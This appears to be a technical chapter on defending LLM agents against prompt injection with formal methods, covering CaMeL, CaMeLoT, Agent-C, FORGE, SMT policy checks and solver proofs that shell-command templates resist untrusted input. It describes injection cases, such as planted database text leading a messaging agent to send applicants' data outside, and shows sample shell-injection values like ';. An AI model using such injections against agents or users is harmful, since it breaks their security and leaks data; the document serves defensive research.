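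A plan-then-execute agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Ana's agent, for example, would commit to opening the README and running `wc`. The README could then influence the arguments of `wc` but could not make the agent start another program. This protection is weaker when the planned programs are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant committed only to `find` and `mv` could still be led to search for private files and move them to a public network drive.

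Fixing the plan also rules out tasks in which the choice of command depends on an earlier command's result. If the database agent's model never receives query results, it cannot switch to a different query when the results fail to answer the question.

### Handling untrusted results by reference

In the dual-model design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged language model plans the work and calls tools but reads only trusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool by name without seeing its contents, and the program fills in the value when the call runs.

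In a narrower version, a quarantined model reads each file and may return only "yes", "no" or one of a few fixed categories. A malicious file can then affect only how the assistant treats that one file. Both versions require the privileged model to plan without seeing the data, which some tasks don't allow.

The privileged model can also write its plan as a short program. For Ana's request, it might write:

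```
readme = read_file("README")
options = ask_quarantined("Which counting options apply?", readme)
count(options, "notes/a.txt")
```

The README can determine the value of `options`, but the program makes the same three calls in the same order whatever the README contains, so the untrusted text is again confined to a marked gap. If `count` builds a shell command from `options`, the developer still has to show that every possible value is safe there, but knows which part of the command to examine.

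CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a fixed plan does not stop a stranger from changing the data in a planned call, such as the recipient of an email, so CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks these records and allows or denies the call.

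### Proving a property of the whole plan

Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks the program that CaMeL produces as its plan before any tool runs. It first converts the program into a finite-state machine whose states are points in the program. It marks a variable as tainted if its value comes from an untrusted source or the quarantined model, or if the value's origin cannot be known before the program runs. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted label among them.

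A model checker, a program that explores every path through such a machine, then tests rules like this one:

on every path, at every step: the plan sends a direct message ⇒ the recipient is trusted

CaMeLoT's machine records only whether a variable is tainted, not what it contains, so a successful check of this rule covers any text a stranger might supply, provided the machine represents the plan correctly. CaMeLoT assumes a loop can run any number of times, which may cause false alarms but does not hide violations in later rounds. If a rule fails, the model checker returns a path that breaks it, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan.

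CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole plan, which CaMeL's policies for single calls cannot express naturally. In a test based on a security team's work, one rule required the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. Nikolaou and colleagues designed seven faulty plans for this test to show the difference between whole-plan and single-call rules. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one.

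On AgentDojo, the separation also blocked legitimate tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans and no attacks present, CaMeL completed 49 of 97 tasks, blocked 26, and ran plans for the other 22 that did not do what the user had asked. CaMeLoT completed 51 and blocked 24. A stronger planning model would probably reduce the 22 failures. The blocked tasks result directly from the policies, although CaMeLoT might have avoided some of its 24 blocks if the researchers had not switched off most plan repair for this test.

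The separation can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applicants' records from a database, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the records in its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as trusted. Text planted in the database reached the messaging agent's privileged model and caused it to send the applicants' data to an outside address.

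To remedy this, Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The failure between agents was therefore rare on this benchmark, though the three-agent example shows that it can happen. The separate channels reduced the agents' usefulness, but only modestly for the strongest models.

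### Checking named and typed arguments

For many tasks, an agent can call a tool such as `cancel_reservation` with named arguments of fixed types, such as a reservation number, instead of writing a command string. Because the arguments are already separated, the checker only has to decide whether the policy permits this call with these values in the current situation.

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) make that decision with Z3, an SMT solver, which determines whether a formula about numbers, strings or other data can be true for some values of its variables. They write an airline's policy as formulas in SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. The formulas contain variables for facts and tool arguments, categories such as membership tiers, and assertions that connect them to conditions such as "the policy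 permits this cancellation". For each tool, an expert also lists the variables that need values and the condition that must hold.

When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts the required values from the conversation and the call's arguments. Z3 then examines this formula:

policy ∧ extracted values ∧ the policy permits the call

If some assignment to the remaining variables makes the formula true, the call runs. Otherwise the checker blocks it and reports the conflicting conditions to the agent. The agent may revise its plan up to three times.

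Winston and colleagues first asked a language model to translate the policy directly into SMT-LIB, but the result contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. When they gave the model Z3's error messages so it could repair the code, it produced 50 to 60 lines of valid formulas that left out many essential rules. An automated reasoning tool from Amazon Web Services then produced about 600 lines, which a language model judged to cover around 95% of the policy.

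Even this version let forbidden calls through. For example, the airline permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the tool translated this as:

booked within the last 24 hours ⇒ the policy permits cancellation

This formula does not restrict later cancellations, so Z3 could still find an assignment in which the policy permits one. A correct translation must also state that the policy permits cancellation only within 24 hours or on another listed ground. People who write policies in English usually leave out the "only". As with a denylist, each omission risks a false allow, because the checker allows whatever the formulas do not exclude.

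For the final version, the researchers gave the tool more specific instructions and reviewed the formulas by hand. They defined missing variables, corrected the handling of times, and ran the benchmark to find rules that were still too loose. Because they evaluated on the same benchmark, the results may be somewhat optimistic.

That benchmark was the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The airline part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. Winston and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The checker reduced the share of data-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success rose slightly and became more consistent. The rate at which all *k* runs of a task succeeded fell by 26% as *k* rose from one to four, compared with 40% without the checker.

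The remaining 29% are not necessarily checker errors, because a call can satisfy the policy and still be wrong for the task. But some may come from missing rules or from values that the language model extracted wrongly. Customers can also manipulate the extraction step, because they write part of the conversation. If the model extracts a false claim about a booking as fact, Z3 will apply the rules correctly but to false information.

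### Rules about the order of calls

Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, an online shop may require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces such rules. Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of every tool call so far with its arguments and output. Developers write rules with operators such as `Before` and `After`. In the shop example, an identity lookup must succeed before the call that opens the order, and the lookup must return the order's owner. Agent-C gets the owner's identity from the shop's database, so a customer cannot change it by lying.

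Agent-C converts the rules and the trace into logical formulas. It then uses Z3 to check whether the trace, with the proposed call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. The check has to consider continuations because `After` rules require later calls. For example, when a rule requires the agent to close a file after opening it, the agent must be able to open the file before the rule is satisfied. If Z3 does not confirm that a continuation satisfying every rule exists, Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another.

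Kamath and colleagues prove that this check is sound, meaning that if the trace complied with the rules before a call and Agent-C allows the call, the longer trace complies too. The proof does not depend on why the model proposed the call, so it holds whatever text the model has read. It assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime, and it cannot show that the rules express what the shop intended.

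Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, and added 17 retail tasks and 17 airline tasks in which a user asks for something forbidden. With Agent-C, every run complied with the policy and none caused the harm the user wanted. Perfect compliance is expected given the proof, so whether the agents could still do their work is more informative.

| Model and domain | Compliant runs without Agent-C | Successful runs without Agent-C | Successful runs with Agent-C | Harmful runs on forbidden requests without Agent-C |
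|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |

The success rates rose partly because runs that finished the task but broke the policy did not count as successful, so violations lowered the rate for agents without Agent-C. Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480 with the open model Qwen3-32B.

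Kamath and colleagues had less trouble with translation than Winston and colleagues did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set of Agent-C rules from the English policy, and a small agent model performed exactly as well with them as with the handwritten rules. But Kamath and colleagues tested the generated rules only on ordinary retail tasks, where a missing rule might never matter.

### Tracing influence through the agent's history

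A rule may also need to depend on which texts influenced a call. In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) describe an early design that uses the order of events to approximate influence. Their rules can stop a call if a certain other event came before it. One rule prevents an agent from posting a chat message with link previews after it has read a document, because loading a preview can send the document's contents to a stranger's server. They demonstrated the method on a few cases but did not run a benchmark. Order is a crude approximation when several agents work at once, since an event in one agent's history may not have affected another agent.

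FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead records a graph of messages, tool calls and results. An edge connects each event to a later event that it may have influenced. FORGE is a reference monitor, a component through which every security-relevant action has to pass before it takes effect. Its policies use Datalog, a logic language from database research, in which `:-` means "if":

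```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first two lines define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on untrusted input, directly or indirectly. Two similar lines define `HasSecret`. The last line blocks an action that sends data outside if it depends on both untrusted text and secret data. Evaluation always ends with a definite answer, and in one test the median decision took less than a millisecond.

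FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are correct. A shell tool makes both conditions harder to meet. FORGE does not cover network connections that bypass the channels it observes, and a shell command can start a program that opens such a connection. A rule about a shell command also needs facts about what the command does, and getting those facts runs into the parsing problems described in the previous section.

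A model's output may depend on everything it has received, so FORGE connects each message a model writes to all the messages in its input. Once an agent has read an untrusted document, everything it writes with that document in its history is therefore tainted. A policy that then refuses all consequential actions is very restrictive. Palumbo and colleagues compared such an information-flow policy, from the earlier system FIDES, with their own provenance policy, which examines each action's arguments. The provenance policy can permit a call after the agent has read untrusted text if the user requested the effect and the destination comes from an acceptable source.

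They tested both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In the results below, the agents also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool list chosen by a language model | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
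| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy kept attacks below 1% and completed almost twice as many tasks as the information-flow policy, but it lowered ordinary task success by about 21 percentage points compared with the reminder alone. A simple list of permitted tools lowered task success by about half as much but let through more than three times as many attacks.

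Policies that encode business rules interfere much less with an agent's tasks. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised average task success across three newer models from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned an explanation that the agent could use to correct its mistake.

### Proofs for all inputs and verdicts on one string

The guarantees of Agent-C and FORGE hold for any text the model may read, but they apply only to the monitor, which checks each proposed call separately using the tool's name, its arguments and the history. They do not cover how the tool uses those arguments, but a template proof can. If a tool named `count_lines` inserts its argument into `wc -l 'x'`, its developer can prove once that no permitted *x* adds a second command. The monitor then only needs to check whether the agent may read that file.

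| Setting | Unknown when the check runs | What the check can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A developer fixes the template | the value in the gap | a proof for every permitted value |
| A model fixes the plan before reading untrusted text | the values of the plan's variables | a proof for all those values, repeated for each new plan |
| An agent proposes a structured tool call | how the tool will use the arguments | a verdict on this call |
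| An agent writes the whole string after reading untrusted text | the state of the machine | a verdict on this string |

A checker can prove a command safe for all inputs only if someone fixes part of the command or plan before untrusted text can influence it. If an agent writes the whole command after reading untrusted text, the checker has to judge each finished string separately, and an attacker needs to find only one harmful command that the checker misreads.

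## Proving a property for every value of an untrusted part

When a developer fixes a template in advance, a short calculation can show whether any value of the unknown part breaks it. Suppose Ana's agent gets a tool that searches one file, and the agent supplies only the search text *x*:

`grep 'x' notes.txt`

The program `grep` prints the lines of a file that match a pattern. The policy forbids starting any program other than `grep`, and a stranger may have influenced *x*. The forbidden pattern is the set of command strings with a command separator (a semicolon, `&`, `|` or newline) outside quotes. Each separator can end one command and begin another.

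### An automaton that tracks quoting

The three-state automaton in the first section handled only single quotes. Handling double quotes and backslashes as well takes five states. The new automaton starts in the "unquoted" state and accepts a string if it is in the "forbidden" state after reading the whole string, so it accepts exactly the strings that match the forbidden pattern.

| Current state | Single quote | Double quote | Backslash | Separator | Any other character |
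|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unquoted | single-quoted | double-quoted | after backslash | forbidden | unquoted |
| single-quoted | unquoted | single-quoted | single-quoted | single-quoted | single-quoted |
| double-quoted | double-quoted | unquoted | double-quoted | double-quoted | double-quoted |
| after backslash | unquoted | unquoted | unquoted | unquoted | unquoted |
| forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

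The single-quoted row is exact, because The Open Group's rules let only another single quote end single-quoted text. Other rows are simplified. The table ignores that a backslash inside double quotes can stop the next double quote from closing the text. A command substitution such as `$(date)` runs a command even inside double quotes and can contain its own quotes. In an example from The Open Group, a double quote inside a substitution does not close the one outside it, but the table would treat it as closing.

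The table also leaves out comments, where quote marks have no effect; here-documents, which are blocks of input text that the shell reads by separate rules; and `$'...'` quoting, in which a backslash can escape a single quote.

Any of these omissions could cause a false allow on a command that an agent writes freely. A developer could avoid that by sending the automaton to "forbidden" wherever one of the missing constructs might begin, but this would cause more false alarms. The omissions do not matter for this template once the developer escapes *x* correctly.

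### Working backwards from the forbidden state

First suppose that the tool inserts *x* as it is. The calculation starts at the end of the command and works back towards *x*.

After *x* comes the fixed text `' notes.txt`. It contains no separator, so it cannot move the automaton into "forbidden" from any other state. The automaton must already be there when *x* ends. At the other end of the command, the fixed text `grep '` takes the automaton from "unquoted" to "single-quoted". Therefore:

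the command matches the forbidden pattern ⇔ *x* takes the automaton from "single-quoted" to "forbidden"

The values of *x* that do this form a regular language, because the same table accepts them if it starts in "single-quoted". A search through the table finds a path of two steps:

single-quoted → (single quote) → unquoted → (semicolon) → forbidden

So the set is not empty. One of its shortest members is `';`, which gives the command `grep '';' notes.txt`. The shell would reject it because the last quote never closes. With one more quote, *x* is `';'` and the command is `grep '';'' notes.txt`. The shell reads this as `grep` with an empty pattern, followed by a command with an empty name, which fails. This second command does no harm, but it shows that *x* can add one.

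A value without a single quote is never in the set, because the automaton leaves "single-quoted" only when it reads a single quote. The developer could therefore reject every *x* that contains a single quote, but then Ana could not search for `don't`.

### Escaping the single quotes

The usual remedy is to replace each single quote in *x* with the four characters `'\''`. These close the quoted text, add a backslash-escaped quote, and open a new quoted text. The shell joins the pieces into one word because no blank separates them. If Ana searches for `don't`, the command is `grep 'don'\''t' notes.txt`, and `grep` receives `don't`.

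Each character of *x* now has one of two effects on the automaton:

| Character of *x* | Text in the command | States |
|---|---|---|
| single quote | `'\''` | single-quoted → unquoted → after backslash → unquoted → single-quoted |
| any other character | the same character | single-quoted → single-quoted |

Either way, if the automaton is in "single-quoted" before a character of *x*, it is back in that state after the character. It is in "single-quoted" before *x* begins, so by induction it is also in that state when *x* ends, however long *x* is. The remaining text `' notes.txt` then takes it to "unquoted". No value of *x* leads to "forbidden", so the set of bad values is empty.

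The table's simplifications do not weaken this proof. The automaton never enters "double-quoted". Outside quotes, it reads only characters the developer chose, namely the template's fixed text and the backslash and quotes of the escaped form. It reads all other characters of *x*, including a dollar sign or the `#` that begins a comment, in "single-quoted", where the table agrees with the standard.

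### Values that begin with a hyphen

The proof shows only that *x* cannot add a separator outside quotes. Like most command-line programs, `grep` takes options that begin with a hyphen, and it could read *x* as one of them. If *x* is `-c`, it contains no single quote, so escaping leaves it unchanged and the command is `grep '-c' notes.txt`. The shell removes the quotes and passes `-c` and `notes.txt` to `grep`, which treats `-c` as the option that counts matching lines and `notes.txt` as the pattern. It then reads standard input instead of the file.

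Better escaping cannot prevent this, because a correct escaping function delivers *x* to the program unchanged, including any leading hyphen. `grep` could therefore still parse an escaped value that begins with a hyphen as an option.

The usual remedy is an end-of-options marker, an argument consisting of two hyphens:

`grep -- 'x' notes.txt`

Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* explains that programs following this convention treat no argument after the marker as an option, even if it begins with a hyphen. In this template the marker always comes before *x*, so no value of *x* becomes an option. The Open Group (2018) mentions another remedy for `grep`, the option `-e`, which makes the next argument the pattern whatever its first character is.

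This second proof depends on the program rather than the shell. The commands `echo` and `test` do not follow the convention, so the marker gives no protection with them. Putting *x* after the file name is not a reliable substitute. According to GNU C Library's *Argument Syntax*, the library normally reorders arguments so that a program finds its options even after other arguments. On the issue tracker of the Austin Group, which maintains POSIX, a contributor notes that the standard allows similar behaviour in a version of `printf` with extra options.

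Neither proof shows that `grep` searches for the literal text *x*. According to Debian's *grep.1p*, `grep` reads its pattern as a regular expression and treats each line as a separate pattern. A search for `a.b` would also find `axb`, because a dot matches any character. For a literal search, the developer could add the option `-F` before the marker and reject values that contain a newline.

### The general algorithm

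Chen, Hague and colleagues, in *Decision Procedures for Path Feasibility of String-Manipulating Programs with Complex Operations*, present an algorithm that does such calculations automatically. Its input is a sequence of assignments and assertions without loops or branches. For the original question about separators, the sequence is:

```
y := escape(x)
a := "grep '" ◦ y
z := a ◦ "' notes.txt"
assert z ∈ P
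```

Here ◦ joins two strings, `escape` replaces each single quote, and *P* is the forbidden pattern. The template is unsafe if some *x* satisfies the assertion.

The algorithm relies on pre-images. The pre-image of a set of strings *L* under an operation *f* contains all the inputs that *f* maps into *L*:

Pre_f(*L*) = { (*w*₁, …, *w*ᵣ) : *f*(*w*₁, …, *w*ᵣ) ∈ *L* }

The algorithm takes the last assignment and combines all the conditions on its result into one automaton. It computes the pre-image of that automaton's language. It then deletes the assignment and puts the pre-image in place of the old conditions, as a condition on the variables to the right of `:=`. Each round removes one assignment, so only conditions on the inputs remain in the end. The algorithm then tests whether any input satisfies them. For the `grep` template, it takes three rounds:

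| Assignment removed | Remaining condition |
|---|---|
| `z := a ◦ "' notes.txt"` | *a* takes the automaton from "unquoted" to "forbidden" |
| `a := "grep '" ◦ y` | *y* takes it from "single-quoted" to "forbidden" |
| `y := escape(x)` | the escaped form of *x* takes it from "single-quoted" to "forbidden" |

The last condition describes an empty set, as the induction above showed.

A template may also join two unknown strings, *y*₁ and *y*₂. The automaton could then be in any state at the point where they meet, so the pre-image has one case for each state *q*:

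*y*₁ takes the automaton from the start to *q*, and *y*₂ takes it from *q* to "forbidden"

Five states give five cases, and the template is safe only if none of them has a solution.

Working backwards also handles templates that use a value twice, such as `cp 'x' 'x.bak'`. The strings this template produces do not form a regular language, because a finite automaton cannot check that two texts of unlimited length are equal. The forward method from the first section builds an automaton for all of a template's strings, so it cannot represent these exactly. For each state *q* that the automaton might be in after reading the first copy, the backward method finds the values that lead to *q* and also lead from *q*, through the fixed text and the second copy, to "forbidden". Each of these conditions describes a regular language, so an automaton can represent the values that satisfy both.

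The algorithm works if every assertion and every pre-image breaks down into finitely many combinations of regular languages. Many, but not all, string operations meet this condition.

### Transducers as models of escaping

To compute a pre-image under `escape`, the algorithm needs a precise model of that function. A finite-state transducer is a finite automaton that also writes output. Each of its transitions has the form (*q*, *c*, *q*′, *w*), which means that in state *q* the transducer reads the character *c*, writes the string *w* and moves to state *q*′. The string *w* may be empty. A transducer for the shell's escaping needs only one state, *q*₀:

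- (*q*₀, `'`, *q*₀, `'\''`)
- (*q*₀, *c*, *q*₀, *c*) for every other character *c*

The algorithm computes the pre-image by combining the transducer with the quoting automaton. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair (*q*, *s*), where *q* is a transducer state and *s* is a quoting state. On the character *c*, it moves from (*q*, *s*) to (*q*′, *s*′) under two conditions:

- the transducer has a transition (*q*, *c*, *q*′, *w*)
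- the string *w* takes the quoting automaton from *s* to *s*′

When *c* is a single quote, one move of the combined automaton represents four moves of the quoting automaton. The combined automaton starts in (*q*₀, single-quoted), and every character leads back to that pair, so the search ends without finding "forbidden".

The same calculation can expose an unsuitable escaping function. As an example of a transducer, Chen and colleagues define a function that puts a backslash before every single and double quote. This suits languages such as JavaScript, where the backslash protects the quote, but inside the shell's single quotes a backslash is an ordinary character. If the `grep` tool used this function, a single quote in *x* would become `\'`. The automaton would stay in "single-quoted" after reading the backslash, then move to "unquoted" after reading the quote. If the next character of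 *x* were a separator, the automaton would reach "forbidden". The pre-image calculation finds this flaw, but a test that checks only whether the function changes every quote would miss it.

Transformations that depend on what came earlier in the text need more states. *OSTRICH2* (Hague, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a string solver of the same name that accepts transducers from its users. One of its example transducers has three states. It skips everything up to the first equals sign, copies the text up to the next one and drops the rest, so `foo=bar` becomes `bar`.

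Unicode has room for more than a million characters, so giving every other character its own transition would make the calculation very slow. Symbolic transducers avoid this by labelling a transition with a set of characters, such as the range from `a` to `z`. *Certified Symbolic Transducer with Applications in String Solving* (Kan, 2025) defines such transducers in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and uses them in a string solver.

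### The question in SMT-LIB

A developer does not have to build these automata by hand. SMT-LIB, the solver language from the previous section, has string operations whose meaning Tinelli, Barrett and Fontaine (2020), in *Unicode Strings*, define. The separator question takes one short script:

```
(set-logic QF_S)
(declare-const x String)

(define-fun sep () RegLan
  (re.union (str.to_re ";") (str.to_re "&")
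            (str.to_re "|") (str.to_re "\u{a}")))

(define-fun special () RegLan
  (re.union sep (str.to_re "'") (str.to_re """") (str.to_re "\")))

(define-fun piece () RegLan
  (re.union
    (re.diff re.allchar special)
    (re.++ (str.to_re "\") re.allchar)
    (re.++ (str.to_re "'")
           (re.* (re.diff re.allchar (str.to_re "'")))
           (str.to_re "'"))
    (re.++ (str.to_re """")
           (re.* (re.diff re.allchar (str.to_re """")))
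           (str.to_re """"))))

(define-fun forbidden () RegLan
  (re.++ (re.* piece) sep re.all))

(assert (str.in_re
  (str.++ "grep '" (str.replace_all x "'" "'\''") "' notes.txt")
  forbidden))
(check-sat)
```

A `piece` is an ordinary character, a backslash with the character after it, single-quoted text, or double-quoted text. These are the ways the automaton can leave "unquoted" and return to it. A forbidden string is any number of pieces, then a separator, then anything. The five-state automaton accepts exactly these strings.

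In the assertion, `str.replace_all` replaces each single quote in *x*, `str.++` joins the parts of the command, and `str.in_re` tests whether the result is forbidden. Escape sequences in this part of SMT-LIB all begin with `\u`, so `"\u{a}"` is a newline and the backslash in `"'\''"` is a literal backslash. A double quote inside a string appears twice, so `""""` contains just one.

The script looks for a value that breaks the template, so the developer hopes for the answer `unsat`, which means that no such value exists. By the induction above, `unsat` is also the correct answer. If the developer replaces the whole `str.replace_all` expression with `x`, the correct answer becomes `sat`, and the solver can supply a value such as `';`.

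The script uses only standard operations, all of which the solver cvc5 supports, according to its *Theory Reference*. In a 2024 competition, cvc5 took about a quarter of a second to answer an SMT-LIB problem that, like the script, combines one replacement with joined strings and pattern tests.

In OSTRICH2, the developer could instead write the transducer as recursive functions, one for each state. Each function takes the remaining input and the remaining output. A call can consume at most one character of output, so the four-character form `'\''` needs three extra states, and `escape` becomes four functions.

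### What each answer allows a checker to do

If the solver returns `sat` with a value, the developer can insert that value into the template and test the result with a shell parser such as Morbig, which does not run the command. If the parser also finds a second command, the developer has to change the template, correct the escaping or narrow the set of permitted values. If the parser finds only one command, the formula does not describe the shell correctly, and the developer should fix it before relying on any of its results.

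The value returned with a `sat` answer may be harmless. For example, `';'` matches the forbidden pattern but starts no other program. But until the developer resolves the problem, the checker has no basis for allowing every command from the template. It has to check each finished command separately or escalate it.

If the answer is `unsat`, the checker can skip the search for separators in every command that the tool builds from this template. It still has to enforce the rest of the policy, such as which files the agent may search. The result also depends on several assumptions:

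- The tool builds the command exactly as the formula describes, with the same escaping function.
- The formula agrees with the shell that will run the command.
- The solver has no error that affects the answer.

A wrong `unsat` is harder to notice than a wrong `sat`, because the solver returns no value to test. Kan reduces the risk of solver errors with a machine-checked proof that one central operation, computing all of a transducer's outputs for a given set of inputs, is correct. The proof does not cover errors in the developer's description of the shell.

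A timeout, or the answer `unknown`, proves nothing. Hague and colleagues' solver splits a problem into branches. It can answer `sat` once it finds a solution in one branch, but it has to rule out every branch to answer `unsat`. If it has ruled out 99 of 100 branches when time runs out, the last one may still contain a value that breaks the template. Good solvers also time out. In a test on 2,000 standard problems, OSTRICH2 left 95 unanswered after a minute each.

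A solver timeout is mostly an inconvenience when a developer fixes the template in advance, because the developer can allow more time, try another solver or simplify the template before any agent uses the tool. A checker that calls the solver while an agent waits has to deny or escalate the command after a timeout. Otherwise, an attacker could get a harmful command through by making the formula too hard to solve in time.

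## Which string constraints can be decided, and by which solvers

A solver can time out because it needs more time or because its method would never finish on the formula. Which cause applies depends on the operations the formula uses and on how its variables depend on one another. A class of formulas is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every formula in it.

### Where decidability ends

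The classic string formulas are word equations, whose two sides join unknown strings and fixed text. Chen and colleagues give this example:

*x* ◦ `ba` ◦ *y* = *y* ◦ `ab` ◦ *x*

A word equation sets two strings of letters and variables equal. For example, *x*`ba`*y* = *y*`ab`*x* has a solution in which *x* is empty and *y* is `b`, since both sides are then `bab`. Makanin showed in 1977 that an algorithm can decide whether any given word equation has a solution. Later algorithms by Plandowski and Jeż need only polynomial memory, even if the variables also have to match regular expressions. Many further additions to the constraints make the problem much harder.

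| Class | Small example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Word equations with pattern conditions | the equation above, where *y* contains only `b` | decidable |
| Word equations with lengths | the equation above, where *x* and *y* are equally long | open |
| Word equations with letter counts | the equation above, where *x* has as many `a`s as *y* has `b`s | undecidable |
| Transducers without further restriction | a given transducer can turn *x* into *x* itself | undecidable |
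| Replace-all without further restriction | *x* is a non-empty string of `2`s, and replacing each `2` by `10` gives the same result as replacing it by `01` | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm decides every formula in the class, but a single formula can still be easy to decide. The last example, for instance, has no solution because one result begins with `10` and the other with `01`.

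Hague, Jeż and colleagues (2025) use that example in *The Power of Regular Constraint Propagation (Technical Report)* to introduce Post's correspondence problem. Given a set of dominoes, each with one word on its top half and another on its bottom half, the problem is to determine whether some row of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same text along the top as along the bottom. In the formula, *x* lists the dominoes in the row, one replacement produces the top text and the other produces the bottom text. A solver that decided all formulas of this kind would therefore solve Post's problem for every set of dominoes, which no algorithm can do.

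The question about lengths was still open in 2025, even for equations in which each variable occurs at most twice, according to *A Uniform Framework for Handling Position Constraints in String Solving (Technical Report)* (Chen, Havlena and colleagues, 2025). A fixed limit, such as a file name of at most 255 characters, doesn't cause this difficulty, because a finite automaton can count that far.

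### Straight-line and chain-free formulas

Researchers have recovered decidability by restricting how variables depend on one another. In a straight-line formula, the variables have an order *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ in which each one is either an input or has a single equation that computes it from earlier ones:

*x*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Any variable may also have pattern conditions. The `grep` calculation in the previous section has this form.

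The chain-free fragment also allows several equations for one variable, as long as the dependencies between equations don't form a cycle. Hague and colleagues found a simple test for it. The test repeatedly removes any equation if its left-hand variable, or every variable on its right-hand side, occurs exactly once in the remaining equations. For formulas built from joining and transducers, the test removes every equation exactly when the formula is chain-free.

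For example, suppose that *z* contains only `a`s, *u* contains only `b`s, neither is empty, and:

- *y* = *z* ◦ *u*
- *y* = *x* ◦ *x*

This is not straight-line, because *y* has two equations. But *z* and *u* each occur only once, so the test replaces the first equation with the condition that *y* consists of some `a`s followed by some `b`s. Now *y* occurs only once, so the test can replace the second equation with the condition that *x* ◦ *x* has that same form. No *x* satisfies this condition, because *x* would have to begin with `a` and end with `b`, so *x* ◦ *x* would contain a `b` before an `a`.

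If the formula also contains *y* = *u* ◦ *v*, the test gets stuck, because only *z* and *v* still occur once and neither is enough to remove an equation. The test also gets stuck on the word equation at the start of this section, although that equation is decidable by Makanin's result. Fairly simple algorithms are certain to finish on formulas in the two fragments, but some formulas outside them are also decidable.

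### Two conditions for working backwards

The pre-image algorithm from the previous section removes one assignment per round. Chen and colleagues prove that it always ends with the right answer under two conditions. The first concerns assertions. Each must be equivalent to a finite list of cases, and each case must constrain every variable separately by a regular language. The assertion that *x* and *y* together have at least three characters qualifies, because it splits into four cases:

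- *x* has at least three characters
- *x* has at least two and *y* at least one
- *x* has at least one and *y* at least two
- *y* has at least three

The assertion *x* = *y* does not qualify, because the list would need a case for every possible string. A case that constrains *x* and *y* separately can guarantee that they are equal only if it allows just one value for each.

The second condition is that, for each operation, the pre-image of every regular language must also break down into such a list, and an algorithm must be able to compute it. Joining, reversing and transducers meet this condition, but conversion from unary to binary notation does not. The binary strings that consist of a `1` followed by zero or more `0`s form a regular language, but their pre-image is the set of strings of `1`s whose length is a power of two, which no finite automaton recognises.

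Replacing every occurrence of a fixed string meets the condition even if the replacement is an unknown string. But Chen and colleagues note that straight-line formulas with this operation and concatenation become undecidable if they can also use string lengths.

The condition fails when the search text is unknown. For example, deleting every copy of *p* from *x* returns the empty string when *x* and *p* are both `ab`, both `aab`, both `aaab` and so on. If the pre-image were divided into finitely many cases, two of these pairs would share a case, and that case would also allow *x* from one pair with *p* from the other, such as *x* = `ab` with *p* = `aab`. Deleting `aab` from `ab` changes nothing, so that combination does not belong in the pre-image. The guarantee therefore does not cover a tool that lets the agent choose both the search text and the text being searched.

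### Memory and time

Even a decidable formula may take too much memory to solve. Combining automata uses much of that memory. If ten conditions apply to one variable and each has an automaton with five states, the combined automaton can have 5¹⁰ states, or almost ten million.

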